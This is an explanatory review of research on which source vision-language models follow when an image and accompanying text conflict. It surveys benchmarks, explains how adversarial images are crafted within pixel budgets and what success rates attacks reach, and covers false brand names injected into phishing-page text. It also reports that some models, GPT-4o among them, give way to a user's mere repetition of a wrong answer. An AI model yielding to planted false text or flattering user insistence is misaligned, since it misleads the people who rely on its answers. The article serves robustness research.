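# Which source vision-language models trust when image and text conflict, and what this predicts about adversarial images

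## How vision-language models combine pictures and words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts or web pages. Many papers call them multimodal large language models, because images and text are two modalities, or kinds of input.

A picture often comes with text that bears on the same question, and the two can disagree. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) gives the example of a model asked "What color is the sky?" when the photograph shows a clear blue sky but the accompanying passage says it is overcast and grey. Some researchers have found that models mostly follow the passage (one group wrote of "blind faith in text"), others that they follow the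 picture, and others that it depends. Other researchers study pictures that somebody has altered on purpose, often invisibly, so that the model answers wrongly. It would be useful to know whether a model's behaviour in ordinary disagreements predicts how easily an altered picture will fool it.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the encoder first cuts the picture into square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and adds information about the patch's position. A stack of layers then lets the patches exchange information, so a vector that at first represented only a pale blue patch can end up representing sky above a roof rather than paint on a wall. The finished vectors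 are the visual tokens. There are usually many of them. In one model examined in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026), a single view of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 576 tokens.

Text needs fewer steps than an image. The language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each in a table. The connecting network then converts the visual tokens into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. In Qwen3-VL, an openly released family of models, it also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The visual and text tokens can then go in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding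 of any other token". For the sky question, the sequence might hold several hundred vectors for the photograph, then a few dozen for the passage and a handful for the question.

The language model mixes the contents of the row through attention. At every layer, each position computes a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on:

$$\text{Attn}(e_i) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. The model computes each weight by comparing a "query" from position $i$ with a "key" from position $j$. The position where the answer begins can therefore draw heavily on the patches of sky, on the word "grey", or on some of each. From the final vector at that position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, which could be "blue" or "grey",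 appends it to the row and repeats.

Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so if the picture comes first, the words can use information from the visual tokens, but the visual tokens can't use information from the words.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced how image information reaches the answer in four models of the LLaVA family. They blocked attention between chosen groups of positions and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in the lowest layers cut that probability by about 60% on average over six kinds of question. Doing the same around the tenth layer, where the question tokens pick up details of the objects asked about, caused a second, smaller drop. Stopping the answer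 position from attending directly to the image made little difference, but stopping it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% on one of the tasks. In these models, image information therefore reaches the answer largely through the question tokens. The inputs included no separate passage that could contradict the image, so the experiment does not show which source the models would follow if the two disagreed.

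Not every model fits this outline. Some, such as Flamingo, keep the visual tokens out of the input sequence and bring them into the language model through extra attention layers. Others feed in visual information at more than one point. Qwen3-VL, using a variation on the DeepStack design, adds features from three levels of its encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Du and colleagues tested which entry point affects the answer by giving the entry points different versions of the same photograph, with one object recoloured from red to blue in only one version. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the later entry points received the recoloured version, against 5% when only the main one did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65 to 74% of answers changed when only the main entry point received it, and none changed when only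 the later ones did. Two models with the same basic design can thus rely on different copies of the picture, so a result from one VLM may not hold for another.

### Four sources of an answer

When an image conflicts with "text", the text can be at least three different things, including a supplied passage, the wording of the question, and what the model learned in training. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the visual input, the textual input and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters, any two of which can conflict. It helps to divide the textual input further into the passage and the question. The sky example then has four sources: the photograph, the passage, the words "What color is the sky?", and what the model learned in training about skies.

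Stored knowledge comes partly from text alone. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and connect the encoder afterwards. The Qwen Team, for example, first trained only the connecting network, with the encoder and language model frozen, before training all three together. A model built this way could answer "blue" in the running example without using the picture. Because stored knowledge and the photograph both point to "blue", nobody can tell from that answer alone which one the model relied on.

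To test whether a model relies on what it sees or what it remembers, researchers make pictures that contradict common knowledge. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of images, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% gave the usual count for the animal or object. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed this, so the models did not need the name to recall the usual number, and apparently recalled it because they recognised the animal in the picture. An image can therefore give a model evidence and also trigger a memory that conflicts with it.

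In other tests, models favor the image over memory. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of conflict, had models complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". With no image, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma3 gave it practically 100%. With a contradictory image, "sun" became more likely, at 26% and 44%, while "moon" fell to 17% and 0.02%. Counting ears takes more careful looking than noticing a sun, which may explain part of the difference. Taken together, the results don't show that models always favor either memory or the image.

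The wording of a question can determine whether a model should answer from the picture or from general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures such as a blue strawberry with two prompts, one about the colour in the picture and one about the colour strawberries usually have. "Blue" is right for the first and "red" for the second, so a model that switches between them is following instructions rather than showing a bias. The wording can also imply something false about the picture. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking "What color is the ball?" about a photograph of a surfing dog with no ball. A model that replies "green" has accepted the question's false premise. The paper's dataset also covers false attributes (a red apple when the picture shows a green one) and false relations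 (a cat on the table when it is on the floor).

The answer format also affects whether models answer correctly. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, took open-ended questions that models had answered correctly and asked them again in yes/no or multiple-choice form. On GQA, a standard set of questions about photographs, three models failed to repeat their correct answer more than 15% of the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention to the relevant part of the image also fell, from 19% to about 12 or 13%. Many studies of conflicts between image and text use multiple choice because it is easy to score, so the format could explain some of the disagreement among their results.

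### Measuring which source a model follows

From here on, a conflict example means a question given with an image and a passage that support different answers. The observed preference is how often a model follows the text or the image over a set of such examples. The most convenient single number for it comes from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*. They obtain three answers from the model to each question: one with only the image, one with only the passage, and one with both. They keep the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differ, and sort the combined answers by whether they match the text-only answer, the image-only answer or neither. The text preference ratio is

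$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{text-following answers}}{\text{text-following answers} + \text{image-following answers}}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and its image-only and text-only answers agree on 40 of them, so those are excluded. On the remaining 160, the combined answer follows the text 96 times, the image 48 times and neither source 16 times. The text preference ratio is 96 / (96 + 48), or about 0.67. A ratio of 0.5 would mean no preference, and 1 would mean that the combined answer never followed the image over the text.

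The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the text nor the image. A second model with 20 text-following answers, 10 image-following ones and 130 that match neither would also score 0.67. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the passages are true, which determines whether a high value is good or bad. Two models' ratios can be based on different questions, because each model's own answers determine which questions count. A deeper problem is that the ratio doesn't show why a model follows the passage. The passage may be clearer than the picture, or the model may give text extra weight however clear it is. Barua and colleagues distinguish these two causes as evidence strength and integration bias.

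### Images altered on purpose

When image and text conflict, the picture is usually unaltered. A person looking at it sees a blue sky, and the encoder should be able to represent one. In an adversarial image, somebody has changed the pixels to make the model answer wrongly. The changes are typically so small that a person still sees the same blue sky.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out the usual definition. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image and keeps it within a budget $\epsilon$, for instance

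$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each value shift by a twentieth of the full range. Other versions of the rule limit how many values change, or the total size of the change. Within the limit, the attacker uses optimisation, a systematic search for the change that best serves the goal. Random noise of the same size has no such aim.

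An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. For the sky photograph, "green", "grey" and "a parking lot" would all count. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand, say "green". The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal, so interpreting it requires knowing the goal. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models with images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and had another language model judge whether the descriptions had changed. At their smallest budget, 0.05, untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks, which had to make a model describe a randomly chosen other picture, succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time. Phi-3.5-Vision had the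 lowest rate for both kinds of attack, 93% for untargeted and 2% for targeted.

Attacks also differ in how much of the model they target. Zini and colleagues optimised against the image encoder alone, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in their four models. Such an attack is meant to move the visual tokens away from those of the original picture, or towards those of another one. The search doesn't use the question or the passage. An attack on the whole model works backwards from the final answer and takes more computation, but it can fit the change to overcome the accompanying text. A change found without the passage may fail once a passage is present. Zini and colleagues only had the models describe a picture, with no passage to contradict the altered image.

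### Two expectations

Now suppose the passage correctly describes the sky in the photograph as blue, but an attacker has altered the photograph to make the model answer "green". Will a model that usually follows text still answer "blue"?

A model that favors text over images might be expected to resist adversarial images when the accompanying passage is true. If the picture has little influence whenever it disagrees with the passage, corrupting the picture should help an attacker little, and the model should still answer from the passage. The same preference looks like a defect when the passage is false. Across a group of models, those with higher text preference ratios should have lower attack success rates, provided that the attacks and passages are comparable.

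The rival expectation is that an optimised image can overpower any ordinary preference. The text preference ratio is measured on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can create visual evidence outside the range those pictures supply. The architecture gives this view some support. Attention weights depend partly on keys computed from the visual tokens, so altering a picture may change how much weight it receives as well as what it contributes. Jain and colleagues list the attention mechanism, the encoder and the step that combines the modalities among the points that attackers can exploit. If this expectation is right, the text preference ratio should be a poor predictor of attack success, and a model that followed the passage in nearly every ordinary conflict could still answer "green" when shown an optimised image.

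## Benchmarks in which the text prevails

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from Deng and colleagues, who tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions from four tasks. There are 1,000 questions about everyday photographs (VQAv2), 1,000 about scanned documents (DocVQA), 1,000 math problems with a figure (MathVista), and 2,500 questions that show a web page and ask which brand it belongs to. Each question appears three times, with the same image but different text each time, for a total of 16,500 test items.

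For the photographs, documents and figures, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions per question. The matching description contains enough information to answer correctly without the image. The corrupted one has a similar sentence structure but supports a wrong answer. For a question about the green vegetable on a photographed pizza, the matching text mentions slices of green pepper and the corrupted text mentions florets of green broccoli. The irrelevant text is a random passage from Wikipedia. A sentence before each text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

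### How far false descriptions mislead

The table gives results for seven of the ten models when the text was false. The text preference ratio appears in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy on photographs, no text | Accuracy on photographs, false text | Text preference, photographs | Text preference, documents | Text preference, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
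| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 |

"Blind faith" fairly describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on photographs when given false descriptions, but it hardly fits Claude Sonnet, which did slightly better with a false description than with none. Deng and colleagues conclude that open models have a stronger text bias than proprietary ones, but Claude Haiku, a small proprietary model, followed false descriptions of photographs about as often as LLaVA-NeXT-7B did.

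The ratio can also mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B has nearly the same ratio on photographs as GPT-4o, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points and GPT-4o's by 8. Many of Qwen2-VL-7B's wrong answers must have matched neither the image nor the text. The ratio excludes those answers, so accuracy is a safer measure of how much the false text hurt this model.

The task also affects how often a model follows the text. GPT-4o followed the text in 18% of disagreements about documents and 49% of those about mathematical figures. It followed the text more often on the task where it was less accurate using the image alone, answering 59% of the mathematical questions correctly compared with 85% of the document questions.

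The results with true descriptions bear more directly on adversarial images. When a model's image-only answer differs from its answer to a true text, it has usually misread the image, much as it would misread an attacked one. When the two answers differed, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the true text 86.3% of the time, GPT-4o 69.0% and Claude Sonnet 49.9%. True descriptions raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs from 79.5% to 92.3%, and Claude Sonnet's from 66.9% to 77.9%. These figures suggest that LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had the worst record on false text, would be the best protected against an adversarial image when the text is true. However, an attacker can search for a change that makes a model confidently wrong, whereas a model that misreads an ordinary photograph may well be unsure of its reading.

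Comparing responses to true and false text also shows whether a model discriminates between them. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true and false descriptions at rates within a percentage point of each other, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet each followed true ones about 40 percentage points more often. Some of that gap probably comes from how the questions were selected, since a model tends to disagree with true text when the image is hard for it. Still, the gap shows that "prefers text" is too simple a description of these two models.

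### A false brand name in a web page

The brand questions test a step in phishing detection. Phishing pages imitate the sites of well-known companies, and a program that recognises the imitated brand can check whether the page's address belongs to that company. Deng and colleagues gave the models a screenshot of a phishing page and up to 5,000 characters of text from its HTML code. For the corrupted version, they added an invented brand name to the text, as in "The official webpage of MobrisPremier". In the prompt, they called the screenshot the primary source and warned that the text might contain an attack.

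Here the false text had almost no effect on the strongest models. GPT-4o had a text preference ratio of 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 1.0%, and neither lost any accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of 3%, but the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, another open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. A logo in a screenshot is easy to read, and the rest of the page's text often names the true brand too, so the models had more evidence against the invented name than against the broccoli.

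Irrelevant text was unexpectedly harmful in this task. On photographs, a random Wikipedia passage lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, by less than one point. When similar material replaced the web page's own text, accuracy fell from 84.4% with the screenshot alone to 16.4%, far below the 60.7% it reached with the invented brand name. The photograph results therefore don't show that models can generally ignore unrelated text.

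### When both sources are easy to read

A model may follow a passage because the picture is too hard for it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*. Their benchmark, MC² (for Modality Context Conflict), has 2,000 conflict examples, each with an everyday photograph and a passage of about 40 words. In one, the photograph shows a birthday cake shaped like a fire truck, while the passage describes a cake that looks like a police car.

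GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the passages. The researchers then used two weak VLMs to select examples that a model could answer from either source alone, and three people checked each one. Every model they then tested scored above 95% with only the image or only the passage. When given both, each model chose between two answers. It got each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded the example if the model's choice changed.

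The reported vision ratio is 100% minus the text preference ratio. Converted to text preference, the results for 20 open models and GPT-4o-mini range from 91.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 18.5% for InternVL3-78B. Fourteen of the 21 models followed the text more often than the image, even though each source was clear on its own. The seven exceptions were GPT-4o-mini, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and the three largest of the four InternVL3 models.

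The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. When asked which sport a picture showed, GPT-4o-mini followed the image in 94% of examples and the text in 3%. On counting questions, it followed the image in 19% and the text in 59%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image on 66% of the sport questions but only 18% of questions about a person's feelings.

Two sources can differ in how convincing they are even when a model scores 95% on each. A passage can state that a girl seems uninterested in her surroundings, while her happiness in the photograph is a matter of interpretation. A model might answer correctly from each source alone but with much more confidence from the text, and accuracy near the ceiling doesn't measure that difference.

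Another result suggests that visual ability still plays a part. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.964 between the vision ratios of ten models and their average scores on seven general tests of image understanding. They take this to mean that the vision ratio is a good indicator of visual ability. It may also mean that models follow images more when they understand them better. Several of the models belong to the same families, so the correlation rests on fewer than ten independent cases.

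### Size, instructions, relevance and order

In both benchmarks, larger models tend to follow text less. In Deng and colleagues' test, the ratio for false descriptions of photographs fell from 85.5% to 74.4% to 67.6% as the LLaVA-NeXT models grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters. On MC², the InternVL3 family fell from 58.8% at 9 billion parameters to 18.5% at 78 billion, but the LLaVA-OneVision family fell only from 73.7% at 7 billion to 69.9% at 72 billion. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 83.7%, while its successor Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at the same nominal size, scored 40.4%. Something other than size must have changed, and training is the obvious candidate. Both groups of researchers shifted models' preferences with further training, and Deng and colleagues suggest that too much text-only training data causes the bias.

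The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on whether instructions can change a model's preference. Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus either on the text or on the image, and its average text preference changed only from 16.8% to 14.2%. They conclude that instructions have a limited effect. On MC², however, an instruction to answer from the image cut the text preference of InternVL3-14B from 45% to 5%, and that of LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 75% to 31%. The same instruction cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's preference only from 92% to 82% and did not usefully reduce Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The effect therefore depends on the model. Where an instruction works, as with InternVL3-14B, the original preference looks more like a default for an ambiguous request than an inability to use the image. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also shifted the preference without retraining, by changing the model's internal vectors.

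To test the effect of relevance, Deng and colleagues used BM25, a search method that ranks passages mainly by the words they share with a query. The top-ranked passage for a question looked relevant but was unrelated to the image. Text preference was stronger for higher-ranked passages, and Molmo-7B-D followed the top passage in just over 10% of disagreements. That effect is small compared with that of a false description, but it matters for systems that automatically search for documents and add them to a user's question, because the search will tend to pick the kind of irrelevant text that distracts the model most.

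They also found that putting the text before the image raised Phi-3.5's text preference, whether the text was matching, corrupted or irrelevant. This result is for one model, and other experiments on order complicate it.

Finally, they compared how certain a model was of each single-source answer. For certainty they used the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

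$$\tilde{P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and taking the $n$-th root keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length. Models tended to follow the text when the text-only answer was certain and the image-only answer uncertain, and they followed the image in the opposite case. When both were uncertain, they often gave an answer that matched neither. The paper that reports this pattern also coined the phrase "blind faith", but the pattern fits a model that weighs two sources by their strength better than one that trusts text blindly.

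### When the user insists

In ConText-VQA, the false text comes as an argument from the user. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, EACL 2026) began with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs. They kept the 920 that all eleven models answered correctly, so every model starts at 100% accuracy. For each question, they picked the wrong option that the models had found most plausible and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

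The messages come in four styles: repetition of the claim, a seemingly logical argument, a claim to expertise, and an emotional appeal. In one photograph, the highest bird is in flight. The logical message says that it is perched, citing folded wings and a lack of motion blur. The repetition message only repeats that the answer is "sitting".

After a single message, average accuracy was 51.7%. GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3% of its correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.4%, GPT-4o 69.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.6%. The researchers sent up to three more messages on the questions that a model still answered correctly. These usually lowered accuracy less than the first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended at 79.4%. Models often became less confident even in the correct answers they kept. InternVL3-8B started with more than 99% confidence in 84.9% of the answers it kept, but after four rounds only 38.8% were still at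 that level. A reminder in the system prompt to examine the image carefully raised the four proprietary models' accuracy after the first message by 4 to 9 points.

The results by style suggest that the two models changed their answers for different reasons, so these figures may not all be evidence of text preference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 81.8% of its answers against repetition but only 42.6% against logical arguments, as we would expect from a model that takes a description of folded wings as evidence. GPT-4o did the opposite, keeping 79.6% against logical arguments but only 26.4% against repetition. The repetition messages contain no description of the picture, so GPT-4o can't have been weighing one description against another. Its behavior looks more like deference to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model might give way just as easily without a picture, but the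 experiment didn't test this.

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of a model's expectations from training and the influence of claims in the prompt, which ConText-VQA does not do. Its 4,026 items, half multiple-choice and half open-ended, are divided into three levels. Level 1 pairs an unusual picture with a neutral question, so only the model's expectations conflict with the image. Level 2 pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that asserts something false about it. Level 3 pairs an unusual picture with a prompt that asserts what would normally be true, so both the model's expectations and the prompt conflict with the image.

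The twelve models include several from late 2025. On levels 1, 2 and 3 in multiple choice, GPT-5.1 scored 77.5%, 83.1% and 77.2%; Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.1%, 78.8% and 95.4%; and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66.2%, 59.6% and 55.0%. The benchmark has no ordinary pictures with neutral questions, so it is unclear how much of the level 2 error rate (21% for Gemini) is due to the false prompt.

Comparing level 3 with level 1 is more informative, because both use unusual pictures and only level 3 adds a false claim. In multiple choice, adding the claim lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 0.3 points and raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 3.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11 points, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 lost 12 and the open model Gemma 3 lost 14. In the open-ended questions, all twelve models lost between 3 and 13 points. These losses are much smaller than most of those in ConText-VQA. The two benchmarks tested different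 models, but they also used different texts, and a false premise in a prompt pressures a model less than a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer.

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so Wang and colleagues also calculate a visual robustness score:

$$\text{VRS} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $R$ is the share of answers, right or wrong, that avoid the false suggestion. A model with 60% accuracy scores 0.60 if all its errors repeat the suggestion and 0.75 if none do. Qwen2.5-VL's average score rose from 0.71 at 7 billion parameters to 0.79 at 72 billion.

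The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 2 to 3 points lower than the ordinary version, and Wang and colleagues infer that reasoning may amplify the influence of a false prompt. This conclusion has weaker support than the paper's others, because a gap that small between two versions of one model is little evidence for a general "reasoning trap".

### What the counts can establish

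The false texts in these benchmarks usually state or strongly imply an answer, while the model has to work out the image's answer. This gives the texts an advantage that has little to do with being text. In Deng and colleagues' checks, GPT-4o answered 90.1% of the questions about photographs correctly when given only a true description, and 78.4% when given only the image. The figures were 84.4% and 66.9% for Claude Sonnet, and 89.0% and 76.3% for Molmo-7B-D. A short description was the better source for these models when it was true, so relying on it is a reasonable policy, though one that fails when somebody falsifies the text.

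A fairer comparison would use two sources of the same kind. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) comes closer by showing one math problem as an image of its text and giving a different problem as plain text. Each source contains a written problem with its own unstated answer. The paper concludes that the source a model relies on depends on the task.

The false passages are also unusually well made. GPT-4o was instructed to keep its wrong description sound, concise and close in structure to the right one. For MC², the language models had to imitate the scene in the photograph and change only what the question asked about. When a real caption is wrong, it is more likely to be out of date or to belong to another picture. Several details will then usually clash with the image, which a model might notice more easily. These benchmarks measure how models handle carefully written false text, but not how often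 models go wrong over the mismatched captions found on real web pages.

The ranking could also depend on who wrote the messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages in ConText-VQA and also resisted them best. It may be the strongest of the eleven models, or its own style of argument may have less effect on it. Testing the models on messages from a second author would help determine which explanation is right.

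A model that follows the text isn't always making a mistake, either. Deng and colleagues ask about the image and warn that the text may be wrong, so a model that repeats a false description has failed at its task. The standard MC² prompt contains no instruction about which source to believe. If a user supplies a photograph of a cake and a note that contradicts it, then asks what shape the cake is, the better response may be to point out the contradiction, but a model that must choose between two options can't do that. In V-FAT, answers that repeated the false or expected claim were more common in multiple-choice questions (32%) than in open-ended ones (17%), though open-ended questions produced many more errors of other kinds.

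These design differences can reverse a model's apparent preference. Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference ratio of 29% on Deng and colleagues' photographs and 84% on MC², although both benchmarks use everyday scenes. GPT-4o-mini followed the image more often than the text on MC², yet it was the easiest model to mislead in ConText-VQA. Anyone predicting attack success from text preference therefore has to specify the benchmark on which that preference was measured.

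### Newer models

All ten models in Deng and colleagues' study date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full test on current ones. The figure of 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B shows that a VLM can behave this way, but it is weak evidence about the systems people use today. The change from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL on MC² suggests that later models rely less on false text. Results on V-FAT's multiple-choice questions about unusual pictures also suggest this, since adding a false claim hardly affected GPT-5.1 and did not lower Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Seed 1.6 show that the improvement is uneven.

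False writing inside a picture can still mislead models from 2026. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited signs in photographs to indicate a false location, then asked 20 models where each photograph was taken. The median error grew from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 8% of the photographs within 50 kilometres of the false location. The models received no separate passage, so the conflict is between two parts of one image, and the results can't be converted into a text preference ratio.

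Barua and colleagues provide the closest thing to an update, a test of four small open models on conflicts between an image and a passage. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma3-4B leaned towards the text more than the newer Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash did. With clear inputs, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image on scanned documents but still leaned towards the text on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes.

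## Benchmarks in which the image prevails or the order decides

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models pairs of contradictory passages, one as text and one as an image. On one of their two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image far more often than the text, two LLaVA models nearly always followed the text, and seven other models tended to follow whichever passage came last.

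### One passage in two formats

Lee and colleagues first had each model answer every question five times without a passage, choosing from a list that included "none of the above". They kept a question only if all five answers agreed, and treated that answer as the model's stored knowledge. Without this step, they could not have told whether a model that repeated a passage's claim was following the passage or would have given the same answer anyway.

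In the first experiment, the model then received one passage that contradicted its stored answer, either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same text in black on white. The questions came from ConflictQA, for which language models wrote the conflicting passages from scratch, and NQ-Swap, which takes real passages and replaces the answer with another name.

Let $F$ be the share of questions on which the model gave the passage's answer in all three of its attempts. The image-over-text gap is

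$$G = \frac{F_{\text{image}} - F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}} + F_{\text{text}}} \times 100$$

The gap runs from −100 to 100, and positive values mean that the model followed the image more. On ConflictQA, the reported figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the passage's answer 53.3% of the time when the passage was an image and 21.3% when it was text. The gap is therefore 100 × (53.3 − 21.3) / (53.3 + 21.3), or about +43.

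Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each dataset, which Lee and colleagues describe as a weak but pervasive preference for images. The preference is very weak outside the proprietary models. On ConflictQA, the gap was +15 for GPT-5.4 and +10 for GPT-4o, but between −2 and +4 for the eight open models outside the LLaVA family. GPT-4o's gap reversed to −15 on NQ-Swap. For most open models, the format of a single passage made little difference.

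Poor reading doesn't explain the remaining differences. Three of the open models transcribed the pictures almost perfectly when Lee and colleagues asked them to, including a LLaVA model that followed text more than images on both datasets.

The images in these experiments are pictures of words, so the experiments test the effect of format and provide little evidence about scenes. In most conflict benchmarks, text has the advantage of giving the answer in words, while a photograph of a cake, for example, only shows the cake's shape. Here both sources give the answer in words, so text loses that advantage. The results apply most directly to scanned pages and screenshots.

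### Two passages that disagree

In the second experiment, each model received two passages at once, one as text and one as a picture. The passages supported different wrong answers, and the model's stored answer was correct. Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice, swapping which passage was the picture, so that a more persuasive passage could not favor either format. They also tested both orders, text first and picture first.

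The gap now compares how often a model follows the picture with how often it follows the text on the same inputs, so it is the text preference ratio (TPR) on another scale, with $G = 100 \times (1 - 2 \times \text{TPR})$. A gap of 0 corresponds to a ratio of 0.5, and a gap of −69 to a ratio of about 0.84.

The table gives the gap for seven of the models on ConflictQA. The last column shows how often a model's preference on an individual pair flipped when the order changed.

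| Model | Gap, image first | Gap, text first | Pairs that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | 16% |
| InternVL3-38B | −21 | +85 | 39% |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 | 67% |
| OmniVinci | −65 | +87 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 | 60% |
| LLaVA-vicuna-7B | −95 | −95 | 0% |

When the picture came first, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text on about 73% of inputs and the picture on 13%. When the text came first, it followed the picture on 74% and the text on 11%. The passages and questions were the same in both orders, so a benchmark with one fixed order could have shown a strong preference for either text or images, depending on the order it used. The reversal is far too large to be chance, even though only 135 pairs passed the knowledge check for this model.

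LLaVA-vicuna-7B followed the text on about 90% of inputs in either order. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, of which it is a version, also favored text in very different tests. It had the highest text preference on MC² and was among the models most easily misled by Deng and colleagues' false descriptions.

A model can have a large gap in favor of images and still reject most false ones, as Claude did. With the picture first, Claude followed it on about 38% of inputs and the text on 4%. On the remaining 57% or so, it followed neither consistently. It may have given its stored answer or answered differently across the three attempts. With the text first, Claude had a larger gap than Qwen2.5-VL-7B (+85 against +74), but it followed the false picture on only 30% of inputs, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

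Swapping the order of image and text changed the sign of the gap for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA. Seven of them leaned towards the later source. GPT-4o leaned towards the earlier one, but its figures are unreliable. With the image first, Lee and colleagues report a gap of +4 for it and a difference of 15 percentage points between the two rates. These can't both be right, because the gap is the difference divided by the sum of the two rates, and dividing by a sum of at most 100% can't make the difference smaller.

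On NQ-Swap, the gap changed sign for six models, or possibly seven, since the paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B opposite signs in two places for the same condition. Many gaps were also smaller, with Claude's falling to +4 and +19. Lee and colleagues suggest that format matters more when the two sources differ more. With the answers blanked out, the original and altered passages are identical in 98% of NQ-Swap's pairs and none of ConflictQA's. Their suggestion fits the results, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as who wrote the passages.

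Telling a model to consider both sources did not reliably make it balance them. When the picture came first, this instruction reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap from −69 to −18 but increased GPT-5.4's from +2 to +71.

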